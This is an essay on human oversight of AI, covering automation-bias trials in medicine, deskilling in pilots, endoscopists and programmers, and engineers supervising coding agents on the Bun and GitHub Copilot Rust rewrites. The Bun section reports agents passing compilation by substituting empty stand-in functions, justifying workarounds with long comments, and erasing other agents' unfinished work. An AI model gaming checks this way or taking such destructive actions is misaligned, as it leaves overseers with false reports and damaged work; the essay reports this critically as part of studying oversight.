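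Three randomised trials with doctors, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), show a similar pattern for language models. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that doctors diagnosed better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but again, doctors with AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

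Those trials measured the effect of ordinary advice, whereas *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested bad advice. In 2025 the researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. They planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The scores average all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

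### What improves detection?

Expertise in the subject helps, but researchers disagree about how much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research came from people with no reason to check. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch and Taib both found bias in radiologists reading mammograms. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of participant.

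Knowing how a particular machine tends to fail may be more useful. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports such a benefit. For SMIRK, the simulated braking system, the overseer would be told that its training images contained no children. They would then know to watch children most closely instead of doubting every decision equally.

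Explanations of individual outputs have produced mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed a manipulated AI suggestion in 65 of 180 cases. When the system also highlighted the parts of the image behind its suggestion, they followed it in 32 of 180. But in Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment, summarised in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations across the studies they collected. The form of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), doctors made the best diagnoses when given step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

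An explanation can expose a mistake, but it can also make the machine seem more competent and leave the overseer feeling less responsible for the decision. Whether it helps may depend on whether people ever learn if the machine was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined Vaccaro's 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, the human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero.

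None of those studies varied the feedback itself, so something else about them might explain the difference. Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt. A software reviewer may not learn that a decision was wrong until two years later, or may never learn it.

An organisation can supply the missing feedback by planting errors, because it knows the answers in advance and can reveal them at once. It could also measure hit rates and false-alarm rates. Dratsch and colleagues did roughly the opposite, opening with ten correct suggestions that gave the system credibility. Finding an error may restore vigilance. One regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said that discovering a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". But the researchers could not tell how long the effect lasts, and overseers who expect planted errors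 may simply raise more false alarms.

Parasuraman and Manzey say that workload affects how well people catch a machine's mistakes, and users of coding agents told Dissanayake and colleagues that they check less when rushed. In the tissue study, however, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct answer, which stayed at about 7%. But when they did give one up under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Managers who look only at how often people go wrong could miss that difference.

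There is less evidence on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect how strong automation bias is. In an article from RSNA, a North American radiology society, Dratsch recommends making users feel responsible for their own decisions. Dratsch also suggests showing the probability of each output, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

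### Trials of training

Most courses on overseeing AI teach people about automation bias in the hope that they will then resist it. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Such training doesn't make people immune, though it may still help. The trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group.

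*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* came closer to testing instruction alone. The researchers showed some radiologists a video on the limitations of medical AI, others a video on its strengths, others a mixture of the two, and a control group no video. All of them then read 15 mammograms with AI suggestions. The videos had little effect, and radiologists in every group tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions. A video is very little training, but the result agrees with what Parasuraman and Manzey found about instructions.

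Changing the interface worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the same doctors saw both the benchmark figure and the light, the trial can't separate their effects. The light also gave them a second opinion from other models, so they may not have become any better at finding errors themselves.

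Some training has improved outcomes other than catching wrong outputs, as Merriman and colleagues' online course for drivers did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they get AI-literacy training. But the training may help them make better use of good advice rather than catch more mistakes.

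Practice with feedback looks more promising than instruction. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it. An experiment that would settle the matter would randomly assign overseers to practise with or without feedback, then compare their hit rates and false-alarm rates on new cases some months later.

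### From mammograms to engineering

Most of these experiments resemble engineering only loosely. A radiologist in a study judges one image quickly, while an engineer who reviews a learned component may have weeks, colleagues and the chance to run more tests. That should make engineers better at finding mistakes. However, pathology or later scans can establish whether a mammogram was read correctly, while nobody may ever know whether a safety case was sound.

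Errors are also far more common in the laboratory than in service. The machine was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main set, almost half of Taib's cases and half of the flawed set of recommendations in Pakistan. People who see that many mistakes have good reason to stay alert. In service, an overseer might go months without seeing one, as Uber's test drivers could. The experiments may therefore understate complacency, but they may also overstate how often people accept wrong advice, if the participants cared less about a test image than they would about a patient.

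The closest study to engineering is the controlled experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 people did Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did.

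Many of them did run checks, but generic ones that would have passed with or without the defect. Others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. Engineers can run another test, which ought to give them an advantage over radiologists, but this helped little when people didn't choose a test that the faulty code would fail.

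## Does supervising a machine wear away the skill it depends on?

Engineers learn to choose a revealing test partly by writing code and watching it fail. If a machine does that work for them, the ability may fade or never form. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that exercised it. Long before coding agents, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about operators of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, with examples from airline cockpits.

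### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from the machine requires skills that operators used to practise in their routine work. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make a few well-judged adjustments and the process moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Bainbridge says that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when. After years of watching a screen, a former expert may therefore handle the plant like a beginner.

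Thinking skills also fade without use. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice leaves them with little. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine has no time to do this.

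When the operator takes over, something has probably also gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Practice becomes rarer as the automation improves, and Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The problem may go unnoticed for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant often used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of the time were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later generations could not be expected to have.

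People can therefore lose a skill they once had, or never acquire it. Researchers can detect a loss by testing the same people before and after a machine takes over. A failure to learn is harder to spot because newcomers have no earlier performance to compare with. A refresher course also can't fix it, because such courses assume that people once learned the skill.

### Pilots who had learned to fly by hand

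Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers varied which systems the pilots could use, including the autopilot, the flight director (a display that shows a pilot how to move the controls) and the flight management computer, which stores and follows the route.

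The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. While arriving at the airport without autopilot or flight director, they left their course in 1 of 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude in 5 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0 and 1. The differences were not statistically significant. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they even sometimes practised flying this way without automation. This counts against Bainbridge's claim about physical skills, at least for people who once learned them thoroughly. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, however, starts from the view that growing automation has notably reduced pilots' manual skills.

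The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and charts. Seven of the 16 misidentified the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, six failed to fly the published heading after that point, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no such errors. All 16 had trained extensively in this kind of navigation, but none still practised it.

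Casner's team also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument faults, then introduced those faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. These pilots were much better at noticing a fault than at identifying it and responding safely.

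The study doesn't show how much skill the pilots had lost because of automation. Nobody had given them the same test before they moved to automated cockpits, and the study had no comparison group who had avoided automation. The copilot in the simulator also withheld advice that a real one would give.

Inattention may be part of the cause. The more often pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56) and the more stall warnings they set off (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But less able pilots may also find it harder to concentrate, and 16 people are too few to settle the matter.

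### Doctors who had got used to a second pair of eyes

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. From then on, whether the tool was on depended on the date of the examination. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 in roughly the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and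 sex. The 19 doctors had an average of about 28 years' experience.

But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many diagnostic examinations as before. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, but the records are too incomplete to tell, since the reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of patients. The centres with the highest initial rates also fell furthest, as one would expect if their first three months had been unusually good by chance. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for adenomas.

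The examinations with AI are puzzling too. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The simpler explanation could be that the second group of patients had fewer adenomas. Another possible explanation is that using the tool had worsened the doctors' own skill by more than its help could make up for. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, arguing that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already deskilled.

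Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly says that studies of this kind can't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters about it.

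Even if AI did cause the drop, doctors with decades of experience probably didn't forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would harm patients just as much as losing the skill, but attention can return much faster.

A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the clinics took it away. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly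 different from their starting rate.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own trial had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may wear off. However, their trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which doctors may be more likely to miss.

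*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could hide some deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

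Together, these studies make a large, permanent loss of skill among endoscopists look unlikely. They don't rule out a smaller or temporary one.

### Programmers who never learned the library

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

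The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that programmers without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
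| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

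The top-scoring group was two people who let the assistant write their code, as the lowest-effort group did, and then asked it questions until they understood the code. So trying to understand the code may matter more than who types it. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Curious or able programmers may ask more questions, and they might have scored well anyway.

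In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and dumber. The trial doesn't prove anything that broad. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so the trial didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. AI can also get in the way when experienced engineers have to learn something new. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience.

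Other research supports this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They tended to improve less if the assistance had replaced their own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and examined a pattern in their practice records that may indicate AI use. The pattern was associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to elite contests. The paper's explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than to replace it.

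It's still unclear how much this matters across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that the evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale, but argues that the data now collected on AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have, and show much less about whether anyone is forming new ones. This makes it hard to tell from those data whether Bainbridge's worry about later generations is coming true.

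### Surgeons who mostly watched

The programmers could choose how to use the assistant, but the trainee surgeons in Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) had much less choice. Beane spent two years comparing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites, and interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading US teaching hospitals.

In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees help and gradually take on more of the operation. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon control the instruments from a console without the trainee's help, so the trainee has far less to do. The approved way of learning, by taking a growing part in the work, stopped working well, even though the robot makes no decisions.

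A minority of trainees became competent anyway, through what Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialised in robotic technique early and got less general training. They rehearsed away from the patient, and they operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required. This evidence is observational, but it shows a problem that personal discipline cannot fix. If experts can do the job without novices, someone has to deliberately create a place for novices.

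### Which skills can people safely drop?

Losing a skill is not always bad. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" and compare the change to what happened with calculators and autopilot. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth.

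Contrary to the claim in their letter, the Polish study does not show such reallocation already happening. Budzyń and colleagues found lower detection but did not measure whether doctors had become better at anything else.

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) gives a fuller account of one skill replacing another. Zuboff spent time in pulp and paper mills that were moving to computer control. Operators had stood next to the equipment and judged the process by sight, touch and smell. Then they moved to control rooms and had to work out the state of the process from numbers on a screen. Zuboff calls the older skills "action-centered" and the newer ones "intellective", meaning that they involve using data to reason about things one can't see or feel.

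For some operators this was a loss. But Zuboff also saw an opportunity, because a computer that controls a process produces a great deal of information about it. Workers who learn to interpret that information can understand the process better than before, provided that managers teach them and give them the authority to act on what they find. The first operators in the control room could connect a number to a vat they had once stood beside, but people hired straight into the control room need some other way to learn what the numbers stand for.

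van de Sande and colleagues offer a useful test for deciding what to keep. Reallocation becomes unsafe, they say, when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. By that test, airlines could let pilots forget how to navigate by radio beacon if the aircraft always had another dependable way to find its position. They could not let pilots forget how to recognise a false airspeed reading.

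The test gives a less reassuring result for software. Engineers need to debug when the AI's code is wrong, and debugging was where the AI users fell furthest behind in Shen and Tamkin's quiz. Forgetting some syntax probably matters less, because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions partly for that reason.

### Do the remedies work?

The obvious remedy is to practise without the machine. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice" and separate records of how well people perform with and without AI. No study described here has compared a group that practised this way with one that didn't.

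The results from the Polish centres cast doubt on this remedy. After AI arrived, doctors there still did 648 of 1,382 examinations without it. If AI caused the drop in detection, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no AI, detection did not fall.

What people practise probably matters. Many of the 747 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp but left on the flight director, which still showed them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues doubt this is enough to maintain the skill of scanning the instruments. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, possibly because their training covers only a few familiar faults.

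People may also use the machine when they are meant to work without it. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio, and engineers may be more conscientious. Even so, an organisation that wants unaided practice would do better to disable the tool than to rely on a rule.

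Simulators are the main alternative where practice on the real system would be dangerous or the event is too rare to practise on. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on retaining skills, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that training fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators may help pilots keep their thinking skills. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* is more cautious, at least about hand-flying, and calls for more research before anyone sets standards for recurrent training.

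Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems, since an operator trained only to follow instructions will struggle when the instructions don't fit. For a learned component, this would mean varying the failures from one session to the next, because an engineer who repeatedly diagnoses the same mislabelled data set mostly learns to recognise that data set.

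A third remedy is to attempt a task before consulting the machine. This makes sense if people learn by running into errors, and the results from the logic-puzzle study and from the programmers who fixed their own errors lend it some support. But neither result comes from telling people to try first. Everett's trial with doctors varied the order, but it measured how well they diagnosed with AI, not how well they could diagnose without it later.

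Trying first may take little extra time. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who asked AI only about concepts took an average of two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher on the quiz. With seven people in one group and four in the other, the comparison is too small to base a training policy on, but it justifies a proper trial.

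## What is left for the engineer when AI agents write the code?

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial each had one chat assistant and two small tasks. By late 2026, one engineer may direct dozens of AI agents that write, review and test code day and night. The engineer types little of the code and may not read most of it. The engineer's remaining work is to decide what the software should do, divide the job among the agents, build checks that expose mistakes, judge the software by how it behaves, and choose when to release it.

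Writing code was already a small part of the job. Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, a figure Dubach cites in an essay on why AI tools have barely changed developers' productivity. But engineers also got to know a program by writing it, and an engineer who supervises agents has to get that understanding some other way.

Two large projects from 2026 show what this work involves. In both, agents translated a program into the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many common mistakes in handling memory.

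### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version by hand in a year, in a language called Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves after use, and Bun had a long list of leaks and crashes because its code sometimes failed to release memory or released it twice. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days that May, using agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is also good publicity for the company's product.

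He first decided whether to translate the code at all. He could have kept Zig and adopted stricter coding rules, but reviewers would have had to notice every breach, whereas Rust's compiler would enforce many of the rules. He also decided to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old, so that his team would still recognise it.

Before the agents wrote any Rust, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then went through the code and listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents himself. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside reading of the project's change history, kiriz considers the planning the most remarkable part.

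Even so, the full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the job across four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would release it a moment later, but Rust released the block immediately. The library would then have used memory that had already been released, and released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake.

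At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of this first draft worked. The compiler later listed around 16,000 errors, which became the agents' next tasks. They were told to get everything to compile, and some did so by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Others added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner noticed both, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. When something went wrong, he generally changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

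The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Once all the tests passed on all six types of machine, Sumner confirmed that they had really run, tried some commands himself, and merged the new code into the main version. He had read a lot of the new code side by side with the Zig, but much of his review was checking that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies and enforcing the guides.

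He didn't release the first Rust version as soon as it was merged. On 8 July, almost two months later, it was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic's own coding tool had been using it since 17 June. In the meantime, the team completed 11 rounds of automated security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

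### What the checks missed

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. They got past the reviewing agents and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One involved an assertion, a line that checks an assumption while the program runs. In the Zig code, the assertion also updated a list, and Zig ran it in every version of the program. Rust removes the equivalent line from the version that users get, so the list was updated only in the developers' debugging version, which worked correctly. The two lines looked almost identical, so a reviewer comparing them would have needed to know this difference between the languages to spot the problem.

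Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. An agent had set a limit to 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment saying the number was temporary. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

For comparison, the new version fixes 128 bugs that are present in the last Zig release. The agents' code was therefore not obviously worse than the hand-written code it replaced, though Rust and the team's later repairs account for some of the fixes. The 128 bugs also show the limits of the tests, because the team had run the same tests on the old version and still released it with those bugs. A translation that passes all the tests matches the original in the cases they cover, but it may still contain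 bugs.

A test can fail because the code has improved. One of Bun's tests gave it a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun stopped with an error. The Rust version used memory more efficiently and could read the file, so the test failed. An agent told only to make every test pass might undo such an improvement, so somebody has to know what the test was for.

### GitHub: 800,000 lines while the product kept shipping

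GitHub's project was larger and more gradual. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the move of the Copilot runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, which took about 14 and a half weeks. Copilot is GitHub's coding assistant, and the runtime manages its sessions, tools and calls to AI models. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

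Sumner had replaced everything at once, but GitHub's team replaced one component at a time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The team submitted each component in its own pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it joins the main code, and issued 135 releases during the rewrite. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 pull requests. It also reports that the team relied on automated tests and human review, and used connecting code to let the old and new parts work together.

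Sumner avoided this approach because it creates connecting code that someone has to remove later. But it makes supervision easier, because if a release causes problems, the team has only a few recent changes to check, and users have been exposed to only a small part of the new code.

GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs. Engineer's Codex reports that the project took about $120,000 for the models and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. This leaves out the reviewers' time, which a manager planning a similar project would most want to know.

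Jovanović also says that no human read all 800,000 lines, which is easy to believe. To read them in three weeks, or about 120 working hours, Toub would have had to read more than 6,600 lines an hour and do nothing else. If all the code arrived in those 128 pull requests, they averaged over 6,000 lines each. A colleague carefully reading 500 lines an hour would need a day and a half for each.

*How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes working with agents while keeping people fully accountable for every line that ships. At least on projects of this size, that has to mean someone answers for the checks the code went through and for the decision that those checks were enough, rather than that someone has read every line.

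### What made supervision possible

Both teams already had a program that did the job. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents well because the old program acts as a specification, and a machine can compare the new program with it. New software has no such reference, and its owners often work out what they want by trial and error.

Bun also had an unusually good set of tests. They were written in TypeScript, so they didn't depend on whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust. On one test machine, the suite had 60,624 tests and made nearly 1.4 million checks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls the project an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents, but without those tests Sumner would have had little to guide him. In *Grit*, Chacon describes a similar advantage when agents rewrote Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. The rewrite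 passes the original's entire test suite.

A team without good tests has to create them first. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Anthropic's coding tool that helps with this. It extracts rules from the old code, with references to the lines they came from, and a person approves a plan before the rewriting starts. The add-on then runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results. Finally, it plants defects in the new code to check whether the tests catch them.

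The planted defects address a weakness that Dissanayake and colleagues found in their experiment with a coding agent, where many people ran checks that would have passed with or without the defect. A test that still passes after someone has broken the code it covers is useless, and an engineer can discover this without reading the code. The rules are less dependable because a tool that derives them from an old program can't distinguish behaviour the program's owners wanted from mistakes they never noticed.

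Old systems also depend on things that aren't in the code. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) gives the examples of knowledge that only long-serving staff have and expectations that other teams have built up over the years. So unsupervised agents may produce something that appears to work but has the wrong design and fragile tests. The engineer's job here is closer to detective work than programming, and much of it is talking to people.

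van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". It is dangerously naive, the essay argues, to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines within months. As a prediction about speed, this already looks doubtful. Sumner's agents added just over a million lines in 11 days. But van Deursen is thinking of governments and banks whose boards would love to believe in a quick fix for their ageing systems. If such a system has few tests and its original engineers have retired, faster agents don't remove the slowest part of the job, which is finding out what the system is supposed to do.

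### How well do engineers judge this work?

Engineers who work with agents have to judge how much the agents help, and there is good evidence that they can get this wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 (METR, 2026). Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

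The tools have improved enormously since then, and METR began a second study in August 2025. Its raw results point the other way.

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

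Bowley warns against reading the second row as proof of an 18% gain, and METR calls the new data unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true gain is probably larger than the table suggests, but can't say by how much.

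METR also had trouble measuring time, because developers who used agents often started another task while they waited and couldn't say how long either had taken. An engineer who supervises several agents has the same difficulty in working out whether doing so saves time.

Asking people doesn't solve this problem. In a later METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. These figures are also self-reported, though the gap between them is plausible, since agents make it easier to do things that weren't worth doing before.

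Sumner estimates that his rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, or roughly 690 days of work. This is also a self-report, but even if it were ten times too high, the job would still have taken 69 days of work by hand, against 11 days for one engineer with agents. The errors METR found were much smaller than tenfold. They matter more for everyday work, where the gain or loss from using AI may be only 20%.

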